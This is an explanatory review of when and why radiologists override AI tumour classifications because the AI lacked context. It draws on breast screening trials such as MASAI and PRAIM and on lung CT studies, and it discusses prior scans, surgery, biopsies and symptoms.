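# When radiologists override AI tumour classifications because the AI lacked context

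## What is an override, and what can a radiologist see that the AI cannot?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for medical imaging estimate from a scan how likely a patient is to have a tumour. Much of the evidence about them comes from breast screening, in which health services regularly invite women, with or without symptoms, for a mammogram (an X-ray of the breasts). A radiologist, the doctor who interprets the images, usually makes the final decision. An override occurs when the radiologist sees the AI's classification and decides against it.

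Radiologists may override a classification because they have information that the AI lacks. A shadow that looks suspicious today may have looked the same for years, or the patient may have felt a lump that barely shows on the image. Context here means facts relevant to the diagnosis that were missing from the model's input or rare in its training data.

Doctors have overruled computers for decades. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, told Knowable Magazine that physicians reject about half of the warnings from electronic medical records, such as those about drug interactions. Those warnings follow written rules that a doctor can check. An image classifier typically gives a score without reasons, so the radiologist has to accept or reject it without knowing how it was reached.

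### From image to flag

Vara MG, a commercial German system, works in a fairly typical way. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The developers trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, on more than 2 million images. The labels (normal, benign, malignant) came from radiology reports, radiologists' markings and biopsies, and later screening rounds confirmed the normal ones. For each new examination, the software scores every image and combines the scores into one number between 0 and 1.

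A threshold turns the model's score into a classification. Vara MG has one model tuned to identify clearly normal examinations and another tuned to identify clearly suspicious ones, each with its own threshold. On average, the software tags about 60% of examinations as normal, raises an alert on about 1.5%, and leaves the rest unlabelled. Such an alert is an AI flag, meaning a score above the threshold at which the system marks an examination or region as suspicious.

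Other products use different cutoffs. Transpara, from the Netherlands, grades examinations from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of them at each level. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, from South Korea, gives each of the four standard views a percentage score and marks a region only when the score is 10% or more.

The AI's score threshold determines which findings it marks for the radiologist. Choi, An and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment*, ran the Lunit software on the mammograms of 392 women with breast cancer. The software did not mark 27 cancers that radiologists had located correctly. In 22 of the 27, it had scored the right spot, but below the 10% needed for a mark to appear. A lower threshold would have marked those 22 cancers but also produced more false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reported a retrospective American study in which the AI's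 intermediate-risk category produced 7,365 false positives on digital mammograms, compared with 3,625 for its elevated-risk category.

### Where the radiologist meets the flag

In single reading, one radiologist judges each examination. According to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, most European countries use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a consensus discussion or an arbitrator settles whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Germany, the two readers work independently, and one suspicious reading is enough to send the case to consensus. In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second reader sees the first reader's decision.

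Software can be used at several points in this process. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used Transpara for triage. Examinations that Transpara scored from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those it scored 10 went to two. The radiologists knew the score from the start, but they first looked at the images without the software's marks. For scores of 8 to 10, they then looked at the images with the marks.

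PRAIM showed its alerts later. The "normal" tags were in the worklist from the start, but an alert appeared only after a radiologist had called the examination unsuspicious, with a prompt to reconsider. In another study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI acted as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read the examinations without seeing the AI's results, and how those above a set score went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Nobody could reject the AI's flag before that discussion.

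Some proposed workflows would prevent radiologists from overriding low AI scores, because no radiologist would see the low-scoring scans. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a retrospective Norwegian study of one such workflow, in which the AI reads first and only high-scoring scans go on to a radiologist. That could cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

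### How to count right and wrong

To judge whether the software or the radiologist was right, researchers need a reference standard, the evidence they take as the truth about a case. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, used a common standard, which was either cancer confirmed by tissue examination or 24 months of follow-up without cancer. Follow-up matters because some cancers, called interval cancers, surface after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one.

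The final MASAI results are a worked example. The counts below combine recalls and detected cancers from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, with interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The two rows for women without cancer were calculated by subtraction.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
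|---|---|---|
| Recalled, cancer found | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled, no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Not recalled, interval cancer | 82 | 93 |
| Not recalled, no cancer | 51,851 | 51,752 |
| All women | 53,043 | 52,872 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detects. It was 80.5% with AI support (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly do not recall, and it was 98.5% in both arms. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive decisions, here recalls, that turn out to be cancer. It was 30.5% with AI (338 of 1,110) and 25.5% without.

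Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*Lancet*, January 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result stayed within the 20% increase that the trial's design allowed. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval is also consistent with no difference or a modest increase.

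The gain in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p=0.031), but it needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening round, and a few might never have caused harm. The gain held for invasive cancers but not for in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

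AI support also cut the number of screen readings by 44%, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, lists limits that the researchers acknowledged, including the use of only one make of mammography machine, one AI product and one round of screening. MASAI also did not measure the effect of overrides separately, because it compared two ways of organising the reading and its totals include every override.

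### Two kinds of override

A radiologist can dismiss an AI positive. In MASAI, the software flagged the highest-scoring examinations as extra high risk, and readers had instructions to recall the women flagged unless the flag was an obvious false positive. In the trial's early safety analysis, Lång and colleagues counted 490 such flags and 189 recalls, so the other 301 were overrides.

These figures also show why a PPV needs a stated denominator. Of the 189 women recalled, 136 had cancer, so the PPV of recall was 72%. The same 136 cancers were 28% of all 490 AI flags. The 28% is a minimum because the 301 women whom the radiologists did not recall had no further tests at that stage. This creates verification bias, the error that arises when the decision under study also determines who gets the definitive test.

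A radiologist can also recall a woman despite a negative AI result. Among the 36,815 MASAI examinations with scores of 1 to 9, radiologists recalled 440 women, 114 of them because of symptoms the women had reported. The programme recalls a woman with a lump whenever her mammogram cannot safely be considered normal. Not all 114 recalls contradicted a clear negative, because the trial classed scores of 8 and 9 as intermediate, and those examinations could carry marks.

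An override rate is the share of AI classifications shown to radiologists that they reject. It can be much lower if the denominator also includes classifications that were not shown. In PRAIM, 3,959 examinations in the AI group crossed the alert threshold, but the software displayed only 2,233 alerts because in the remaining cases the radiologist using it had already judged the examination suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156. The rejected alerts made up 52% of the alerts shown, but 29% of the examinations that crossed the threshold.

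The number of overrides also depends on whose decision counts. Only 541 of the 1,077 accepted alerts led to a recall. In the other 536 cases, a reader changed their assessment to match the AI's, but the programme still cleared the woman. Counting overrides by readers' clicks omits these cases, even though the final decision went against the flag.

### Why disagreement is not the same as override

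Discordance means that the AI and the radiologist disagree about the same examination, whether or not the radiologist saw the AI's output. Researchers can measure it easily by running software over old scans and comparing the scores with the radiologists' original reports. The 27 cancers that only the radiologists located in the study by Choi and colleagues are cases of discordance, not overrides, because no radiologist there rejected a low AI score after seeing it.

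A count of disagreements between separate readings cannot stand in for a count of overrides, because radiologists read differently when they can see the AI's score. Some disagreements would disappear once the radiologist saw the score, either because the AI was right or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag something, when it is wrong. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared readings with and without AI support on 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. After double reading and consensus, radiologists without AI detected 307 of the 379 cancers and correctly cleared 255 of the 379 women without cancer. With AI support, they detected 284 and cleared 326. They missed 39 cancers that they had detected without AI, and detected 16 that they had missed without it. The size of this shift may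 not carry over to ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer.

In PRAIM, 8,032 examinations went to the consensus conference although the software had tagged them as normal. Some of these referrals were the first step towards an override. Others may have come from a reader who had not seen the tag, because in more than half of the AI group only one of the two readers used the AI viewer.

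### What the radiologist has and the model lacks

An image-only model receives the pixels of one examination. The radiologist may also have:

- Earlier scans. Over 90% of examinations in one study that *Expanding Horizons*, a review of AI in breast imaging, cites came with an earlier mammogram for comparison. Radiologists use it to tell a growing lesion from a static one. Comparison can mislead too, since normal changes in the breast or in its position sometimes look suspicious.
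- Stability over time. A finding that has not changed for two years or more is probably benign, and *New Frontiers in Breast Cancer Imaging* notes that much breast AI does not take this into account.
- Symptoms, such as a lump, pain or discharge from the nipple.
- The medical record, including past operations and biopsies.
- Other imaging, for instance an ultrasound of the same breast.

*Reason Like a Radiologist* (2025) presents BoxMed-RL, a system that writes radiology reports, and acknowledges that the system interprets each image in isolation and so cannot tell a new lesion from an old, stable one. The product Vara MG, however, includes earlier mammograms in its score when they are available, so what counts as context depends on the system.

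Radiologists don't always mention clinical context in their reasoning, even when they have it. *CheXthought* (2026), a dataset of chest X-ray readings, contains step-by-step reasoning written by radiologists and trainees. They referred to clinical context in 54.9% of the 84,515 records where it was available. Records that mentioned it were slightly more accurate (29.4% against 24.9%). The readings covered many chest conditions, not just tumours.

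### Three meanings of "missing from the training data"

The phrase covers three different problems, and each has its own remedy.

Sometimes the AI was never given the relevant fact. A network that receives only pixels cannot take into account a lump that the woman mentioned at her appointment. Training it on more mammograms would not fix this, because it would need a new input for that information.

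In other cases, the kind of patient was rare in the training data or excluded from it. *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector* describes the original training set of the Lunit software, which contained mammograms from 36,468 women with breast cancer and 133,762 healthy controls. A woman whose earlier biopsy proved benign does not clearly belong to either group, so the training set may have included few women like her. A similar problem can arise when a clinic uses a screening algorithm on patients who come in with symptoms, as in *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography*. Training on more of these patients could help.

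In other cases the patient is typical, but the AI was not trained on images from that equipment or site. The Lunit training images came from five institutions (three in South Korea, one in the United States and one in the United Kingdom) and from three manufacturers' machines. Lång and colleagues expect AI performance to vary with technical factors such as image processing. The radiologist knows from experience how the local machine's images normally look. The remedy is to train or test the AI on images from that site.

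Rare patients and unfamiliar machines are both examples of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on. A missing input can cause errors even without such a shift.

In a single patient, the explanations are hard to separate. Choi and colleagues describe a 53-year-old woman who came to hospital with a lump in her left breast. The mammogram showed a mass 3.7 cm across, and the software gave it a score of 0.85%. The radiologists knew she had come in with a lump, information the software did not have. But the mass was plainly visible, and Choi and colleagues attribute the low score to its smooth oval outline, which looked benign. The biopsy showed invasive mucinous carcinoma, a type that made up only 8 of their 392 cancers, so the network's training data may also have included few examples of it.

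## Which missing facts lead radiologists to reject AI findings on mammograms?

Researchers repeatedly cite six facts to explain why a radiologist and an AI disagree about a mammogram: the stability of a finding since earlier scans, past breast surgery, a past biopsy, a mastectomy, symptoms, and the harmless type of some calcium deposits. Most of these can lead a radiologist to judge a suspicious-looking finding harmless, but a symptom usually makes an unremarkable image suspicious.

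Researchers have mostly inferred radiologists' reasons for rejecting AI findings by looking at the patients and findings on which radiologists and AI disagreed. Unless noted otherwise, the studies below compared separate readings by radiologists and AI, so they show disagreements rather than overrides.

### False alarms at UCLA

Tara Shahrvini, Erika Wood and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) compared false alarms in detail in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Radiologist False Positives on Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Examinations* (*American Journal of Roentgenology*, 2025). Tomosynthesis takes X-rays of the breast from several angles and combines them into a stack of thin slices. The researchers ran the AI system Transpara on 3,183 tomosynthesis screening examinations of 2,977 women from 2013 to 2017, which radiologists had already read without AI. They counted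 a result as a false positive if the woman had no breast cancer diagnosis within a year but the AI had rated her examination as elevated risk or the radiologist had asked for more imaging.

The AI and the radiologists each raised a false alarm on about 10% of examinations, but mostly on different ones. AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists* reports 233 false positives for the AI alone, 237 for the radiologists alone and 71 for both. According to Hall (2025), in *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI*, the AI and the radiologists had flagged the same finding in only 46 of those 71.

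The women differed too:

| | AI-only false positives | Radiologist-only false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 60 | 52 |
| Dense breasts | 24% | 57% |
| Earlier breast imaging | 95% | 78% |
| Earlier breast surgery | 37% | 11% |
| Past breast cancer | 13% | 4% |

In the false-positive examinations, the AI alone marked 932 findings, the radiologists alone marked 315, and both marked 49. Benign calcifications made up 40% of the AI-only findings, asymmetries (areas that look denser than the matching area of the other breast) 13%, and benign changes after surgery 12%. The radiologists' own false alarms were most often masses (47%), followed by asymmetries (19%) and calcifications of uncertain type (15%).

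The table is consistent with the idea that radiologists dismiss many AI flags because they know about an operation or can look at an old scan, but it does not prove it. The women with AI-only false positives were eight years older on average, and older women have had more time to accumulate both operations and scans. Working out how much surgery raises the chance of an AI flag would also require the share of all 2,977 women who had had surgery. If that share were close to 37%, the radiologists' 11% would be the figure that needed explaining.

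### Benign calcifications

Calcifications are specks of calcium that appear white on a mammogram. Many healthy breasts contain them, but certain shapes and groupings can be the first sign of cancer in the milk ducts. The UCLA researchers gave three typical examples of the AI's false alarms: calcifications in the skin of a 49-year-old woman, in the blood vessels of a 71-year-old, and round dystrophic ones in a 63-year-old. Dystrophic calcifications form in damaged tissue, for instance after surgery.

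A radiologist can often recognise these types of calcification from the image alone. Calcium in an artery wall, for example, tends to form two parallel lines. The AI had the same image and still flagged them, so missing facts are a poor explanation for many of these disagreements. Calcifications are also too common to have been absent from the training images. The largest group of AI-only findings at UCLA therefore probably arose more from the software's difficulty in telling patterns apart than from missing context.

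*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in actual overrides. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could accept, dismiss or add to boxes marking what a first reader, either the AI or another radiologist, had found suspicious. They dismissed 29 of the AI's 46 boxes (63%) around benign macrocalcifications, which are large and usually harmless. They also dismissed 81 of its 177 boxes around benign microcalcifications (46%), but only 9 of 42 around benign masses (21%).

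The researchers had excluded women with past breast surgery, so knowledge of an operation cannot explain those dismissals. In half of the cases, the radiologists did not know whether a box came from the AI or from a colleague. By the researchers' count, 13 of the AI marks the radiologists dismissed were on real cancers.

Other calcifications are harder to judge. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two models, the Lunit software and a research model from the Norwegian Computing Center, on 130,031 screening mammograms of 42,371 women at a Norwegian hospital. They drew a sample of 120 examinations that both models placed in the top 5% of risk scores but two radiologists had called normal, all from women who stayed free of cancer through the next two screening rounds. For comparison, they drew 120 high-scoring examinations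 in which screening had found cancer.

In the cancer-free group, the Lunit software marked calcifications with no other abnormality in 72% of examinations, and the research model did so in 68%. Calcifications alone accounted for 25% of the cancers. Spiculated masses, which have spiky edges, made up 29% of the cancers and did not occur in the cancer-free group.

But only about 15% of the calcifications in the cancer-free group were of a plainly benign type. About three quarters were amorphous, meaning too small or hazy to have a clear shape. Martiniussen and colleagues note that earlier studies, including the UCLA study, found benign types to be the most common. They suggest that the difference may arise because they included only examinations that both models flagged, and because radiologists may not agree on what to call benign.

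Radiologists sometimes send such uncertain cases for biopsy. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* (2025) examined 212 findings, 162 of them calcifications, that radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York had sent for an X-ray-guided biopsy. Of the 212, 40 were malignant, so most of the biopsies were of harmless findings for which the radiologists could not rule out cancer from the image.

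### Stability since earlier scans

An earlier scan can settle some doubts about a cluster of hazy specks by showing whether it is old or new. A model that receives only the current image must give the same score to old and new clusters that look alike.

Martiniussen and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much earlier mammograms affect radiologists' ratings. Two experienced radiologists reviewed the 120 cancer-free examinations together, with the AI's marks in view. They had the women's earlier mammograms for 60 examinations and rated 56 of those (93%) as normal. For the other 60, they had no earlier images and rated only 35 (58%) as normal. The Norwegian programme sends any case rated above normal to a consensus discussion, so 4 women in the first group would have gone to discussion, compared with 25 in the second.

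The size of that gap is uncertain. The two groups contained different women, and the reviewers knew that none of the women had cancer, which probably made the reviewers more lenient with both groups. To measure the gap properly, the same reviewers would have to judge the same examinations with and without the earlier images.

The original screening readers had rated all 120 examinations as normal, which was a condition for inclusion. The researchers interpret the reviewers' higher ratings as automation bias. But every woman in the sample had attended an earlier screening round, so the original readers may have had earlier images that the reviewers of the second group lacked. Either explanation could account for some of the 25.

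A second UCLA study, by Iris Chen and colleagues, names the lack of earlier scans as a possible reason for the AI's many false alarms. It covered more than 30,000 examinations, which 11 radiologists had read without AI. AuntMinnie's *AI interpretation leads to high NPV, recall rates in breast imaging* lists the share of examinations that the radiologists recalled and the share that Transpara would have recalled at two thresholds:

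| | Radiologists | AI, elevated risk only | AI, intermediate or elevated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall rate, 26,693 digital mammograms | 7.2% | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Sensitivity, digital mammograms | 88.6% | 74.4% | 94.0% |
| Recall rate, 4,824 tomosynthesis examinations | 6.9% | 12.1% | 31.9% |
| Sensitivity, tomosynthesis | 83.8% | 78.4% | 89.2% |

Chen and colleagues offered two explanations for the AI's higher recall rate. The software could not use earlier examinations, and on tomosynthesis it processed only the slices, not the synthetic mammogram, a flat picture computed from those slices. The AI's recall rate was also about twice the radiologists' on ordinary digital mammograms, which involve no synthetic picture, so only the lack of earlier examinations could explain the higher rate in both groups.

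A badly chosen threshold is not a sufficient explanation either, because at the elevated-risk threshold the AI already recalled more women than the radiologists and found a smaller share of the cancers. A higher threshold would miss still more. This comparison favours the radiologists somewhat, because their recalls led to the biopsies that confirmed many of the cancers. Chen and colleagues did not test either explanation by giving the software the missing images. Some newer models do read earlier scans, and their results provide more direct evidence.

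### Surgical scars

A surgical wound can pull the surrounding tissue towards it as it heals. On a mammogram, this may appear as lines that converge on a point, called architectural distortion, which is also a sign of cancer. A radiologist who knows where and when the surgeon operated can check whether the distortion lies at that site. Earlier scans also help, because a scar normally stays the same or fades, and one that grows needs investigation.

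The operation can also be a reason for more suspicion, because if it removed a cancer, the cancer may come back near the scar. Of the women with AI-only false positives at UCLA, 13% had had breast cancer. For them, the same history that explains the distortion also raises the risk of another cancer.

Changes after surgery made up 12% of the 932 AI-only findings, or roughly 110. They are the clearest cases in the UCLA data where a fact outside the image could have changed the AI's answer. They were far fewer than the benign calcifications, though surgery can also cause calcifications. Martiniussen and colleagues could not check how many of their Norwegian cases involved calcifications from surgery because they had no information on past operations.

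However, adding AI-based detection to mammograms reduced recall rates in one study of women under surveillance after breast-conserving therapy (summarised in Imaging Technology News, 2021). In this therapy, the surgeon removes the tumour and leaves the rest of the breast. Radiologists in that study used the AI as an aid to reading, while the UCLA researchers counted every mark the software made on its own. A scar may well trigger a false mark that does no harm once a radiologist has looked at it.

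### Past biopsies

A biopsy removes only a small sample of tissue, so a lump found to be benign often remains in the breast and appears again on the next mammogram. A radiologist who knows the biopsy result can discount the lump, but an image-only model has to classify it without that result. One would therefore expect radiologists to flag women with a past benign biopsy less often than the AI does.

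Athanasios Zouzos and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm found no such advantage. In *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector*, they ran the Lunit software on screening mammograms that two radiologists had read. Among 59 women who had a benign biopsy before the mammogram and never developed breast cancer, the AI flagged 5 (8.5%), and the radiologists recalled 4 (6.8%) after a consensus discussion.

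Both rates were lower among the 7,371 healthy women without a biopsy. The AI flagged 3.6% of them, and the radiologists recalled 1.0% after consensus discussion. The relative difference between the two groups was larger for the radiologists than for the AI, although the radiologists had access to the biopsy results. The researchers called this unexpected. One possible reason is that some benign breast conditions raise the risk of cancer, so a past biopsy may make a radiologist more careful.

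But 59 women are too few to show much. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 16% for 4 of 59 women, and about 4% to 18% for 5 of 59. If knowing the biopsy result halved the number of flags, two or three fewer women in this sample would be flagged, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also did not check whether the AI had reacted to the biopsied spot or to something else in the breast. A reader who had access to a biopsy result may not have consulted it.

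The timing of the biopsy may matter. The AI flagged 3 of the 9 women biopsied in the six months before the mammogram, 2 of the 39 biopsied six months to two years before it, and none of the 16 biopsied earlier. Fresh bruising or scarring from the needle would produce that pattern, but the first group was small and the differences were not statistically significant.

The paper also reports that the AI flagged 11% of all women with a benign biopsy, compared with 3.5% of healthy women without one. This difference is easy to misread, because 170 of the 234 women behind the 11% figure had their biopsy after the mammogram, often because the radiologists had recalled them. For those women, there was no earlier result for either the radiologists or the AI to consider.

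### Mastectomy

After a mastectomy on one side, the follow-up mammogram shows only the remaining breast. Radiologists normally compare the two breasts, because a dense patch in one with no match in the other is a warning sign. With only one breast, they can still look at older images of it, and they know that the woman has a raised risk of a second cancer. Most AI systems learned from images of both breasts, so a single breast is an unusual input for them.

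Jung Min Chang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital compared a commercial AI system with radiologists' readings in 4,184 women who had had one breast removed, 111 of whom proved to have cancer in the remaining breast. The Radiological Society of North America describes the results in *AI May Improve Cancer Detection After Mastectomy*. The team first ran a simulation to check that the software could work with one breast. The AI then detected 73 of the cancers (65.8% sensitivity), and the radiologists detected 61 (55.0%). Specificity was 91.5% for the AI and 98.1% for the radiologists.

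Among the 4,073 women without cancer, those percentages amount to about 346 false positives for the AI and 77 for the radiologists. The AI found 16 cancers that the radiologists missed, the radiologists found 4 that the AI missed, and both missed 34. A radiologist who rejected every AI flag in this group that looked unconvincing would have been right most of the time, but could have dismissed some of those 16 cancers.

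Chang attributes the false positives partly to the design of most AI systems, which analyse each image without comparing it with other views or earlier examinations. This is plausible, but these results cannot confirm it, because a lower threshold could also explain the AI's higher sensitivity and lower specificity. Comparing specificity at the same sensitivity would show whether the AI raised more false alarms than its threshold explains.

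If context does explain the gap, the earlier images are a more likely explanation than the medical history. Knowing that a woman has had breast cancer should make a radiologist more inclined to recall her, yet the radiologists flagged far fewer women than the AI did.

### Symptoms, and the cancers that AI leaves unmarked

A symptom changes the probability of cancer before anyone looks at the image. Suppose a faint shadow is five times as common in women with cancer as in women without cancer. In a screening population where 0.6% of women have cancer, the shadow raises a woman's probability to about 3%. In a woman whose lump already put the probability at 10%, the same shadow raises it to about 36%. (The fivefold ratio and the 10% are illustrative.) A radiologist who knows about the lump can reasonably call for more tests after seeing an image that would pass as normal in a woman without one.

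Radiologists do override AI in practice because it lacks context, as the 114 symptom-related recalls in the MASAI trial showed. The older Korean study by Choi and colleagues is the most detailed source on how symptoms and earlier scans affect cancer detection.

The 27 cancers that only the radiologists located were among 57 that the Lunit software had left unmarked. The radiologists knew the women's symptoms and could look at any earlier mammograms. In 13 of the 27, a comparison with an earlier mammogram had shown a new or changed lesion. In 10 the woman had symptoms, usually a lump. Three women had both, which leaves 7 with neither. (The paper's text puts the number with neither at 10, but its case-by-case list gives 7.)

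Two of the listed cases show how each fact could matter. A 78-year-old woman without symptoms had a 1 cm asymmetry in dense tissue, which the software scored at 0.08%. Comparison with an earlier mammogram showed that the area was new or had changed. A 40-year-old woman with very dense breasts had a 3.2 cm asymmetry, which the software scored at 0.28%, and she had a lump that could be felt.

Choi and colleagues also measured how well each reading matched the true location of the cancer. They used the kappa coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

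| Group of women | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| New or changed lesion since earlier mammogram (103) | 0.944 | 0.707 |
| No such comparison or no such change (289) | 0.778 | 0.694 |
| Symptoms (180) | 0.917 | 0.777 |
| No symptoms (212) | 0.742 | 0.636 |

Both the radiologists and the AI did much better in women with symptoms, although the AI had no information about the symptoms. Tumours that cause symptoms are often larger and easier to see, so most of the radiologists' improvement could come from the images, and only a small part from knowing about the symptoms.

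Earlier mammograms look more important, because they were associated with a large improvement for the radiologists and almost none for the AI. But the study's definition exaggerates this effect. An earlier mammogram counted as influential when the radiologists saw a new or changed lesion, and they could hardly see a change in a lesion they had missed. Successful readings were therefore more likely to be in the "influential" group. The same problem affects the study's estimate that an influential earlier mammogram multiplied the odds of a correct location by 8.55, which was also imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.51 to 29.09).

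Knowing about a symptom did not always help radiologists locate the cancer. The AI located 4 cancers that the radiologists did not, and 3 of the women with those cancers had a lump. Because every woman in the study had cancer, the study cannot show how often symptoms or old scans lead radiologists to recall healthy women.

The software's 10% threshold explains some of the AI's 27 misses, but few of the missed cancers scored close to it. A 5% threshold would have marked only 7 of them, and 13 scored under 1%. A threshold low enough to catch those 13 would also flag a great many healthy women. The evidence that the software scored the right spot in 22 of the 27 cases is weaker than it seems, because the case list gives the AI's location only as left or right, and a guess would pick the correct breast half the time.

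## Does missing context also matter for tumours of the lung, brain, prostate and other organs?

Missing context probably matters for these tumours too, but the evidence is thinner than for the breast. The meaning of a lung nodule, a treated brain tumour or a dark patch in the prostate can depend on facts that a single scan does not contain. In several of the studies below, radiologists could see the AI's output when they disagreed with it, but none of these studies recorded why a radiologist rejected a particular finding while reporting on a patient. As with mammograms, the role of context has to be inferred, here mainly from the information that the radiologists and the AI each had.

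### Lung: has the nodule grown?

Computed tomography (CT) combines X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. On a chest CT, radiologists often find nodules, small spots that are mostly scars or traces of old infections but occasionally early cancers. The most useful missing fact is usually whether the nodule has grown. As with breast findings, a solid nodule that has not changed in two years is probably benign. Growth is easy to underestimate by eye because a nodule that widens from 6 mm to 7.6 mm has doubled in volume.

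*End-to-end lung cancer screening with three-dimensional deep learning* (Ardila, Kiraly and colleagues, 2019) compared six radiologists with a model, built by Google researchers, that could read a patient's current CT together with an earlier one. When no earlier CT was available, the model outperformed all six, with a false-positive rate 11 percentage points lower and a false-negative rate 5 points lower. When an earlier CT was available, the radiologists matched the model.

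The radiologists seem to have gained more from the earlier scans than the model did. But the model could use those scans too, so the study does not show what happens when only the radiologist has them. The radiologists and the model also read the scans separately, so their disagreements were not overrides.

*Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* (Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the usual clinical situation. The AI used only the current CT, while the radiologists also had any earlier CTs. Six radiologists in the United States and six in Japan judged a total of 627 patients, 141 of whom were diagnosed with lung cancer within two years. They read each case once with the AI's output and once without, a month apart.

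The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader or model rates a randomly chosen patient with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| AUC | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Radiologists with AI | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| AI alone | 0.75 | 0.88 |

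The radiologists beat the AI only in Japan, but they should have done so in both countries if most cases depended on earlier scans. This comparison is a weak test, though. The Japanese cases included only 17 cancers, so the AI's score there is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.97). For each patient with cancer, the researchers also chose the earliest scan from the two years before diagnosis, which probably left many patients with no older scan to compare. The radiologists recorded how suspicious they were and what they recommended, but not why they departed from the AI.

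Some of what looks like missing history may also be visible in the image. *Improving the specificity of lung cancer screening CT using deep learning*, an earlier Google study, compared a model with Lung-RADS, the American scoring system for lung nodules. Neither used earlier scans. The study reports that radiologists then reviewed the disagreements and that the model may have been better at telling scars from early cancers, though the researchers called this analysis preliminary.

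Radiologists may still accept the AI's false alarms when they have access to context. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection* (2024), a systematic review, covered 11 studies with 19,770 patients. Radiologists who used AI generally found more nodules that needed action, but they correctly cleared 3 to 7 percentage points fewer of the people without such nodules. The reviewers rated all 11 studies at high risk of bias. By contrast, in the study by Kiraly and colleagues, AI support raised specificity by 5.5 points in the United States and 6.7 in Japan.

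### Lung software in daily use

The evidence closest to real overrides in clinical practice comes from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) examined 650 consecutive chest CTs that a commercial AI tool had processed. Eighteen chest radiologists wrote the reports with full access to the AI's output. The reports fully matched that output in only 104 cases (16%). A senior radiologist reviewed the other 546 and sided with the original report in all but two.

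In 340 of the 546, the disagreement concerned a nodule that the researchers considered important enough to affect the patient's care:

| Main disagreement | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Whether the nodule was there | 180 |
| Its size | 70 |
| Which lobe of the lung it was in | 50 |
| Its density (for example, solid or partly solid) | 40 |

Missing context is a poor explanation for the last three rows. The current scan shows which lobe a nodule is in and how wide it is, so a radiologist doesn't need an older CT for either. An older scan could matter more in the first row, for example by helping a radiologist notice a faint new spot.

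The 84% disagreement rate is also not an override rate for tumour classifications, because the tool finds and measures nodules but does not estimate whether they are cancer. The radiologists had access to its output, but Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues suspect that many did not rely on it, and radiologists cannot override a result they have not read. The reviewing radiologist saw both the report and the AI's output, and the study had no biopsies or follow-up to show which was right. The count of important disagreements may also be too high, because the study generally set the threshold for an important solid nodule at 6 mm, yet its examples include missed nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm.

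An experiment in the Netherlands shows how much disagreement remains when radiologists have almost no context beyond the images. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 radiologists and trainees to assess seven CT scans each, giving them only the patient's age and sex besides the images. The participants recorded their own assessment first, then saw the AI's findings and could change their answers.

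In 114 of the 140 assessments, the AI and the unaided radiologist found different sets of nodules. The radiologists changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 assessments, so in at least 87 they kept their original count despite a different result from the AI. These 87 cases are close to overrides of the AI's detections, and knowledge of growth or past illness cannot explain them. The radiologists changed their estimate of the cancer risk in 32 assessments and their follow-up advice in 12.

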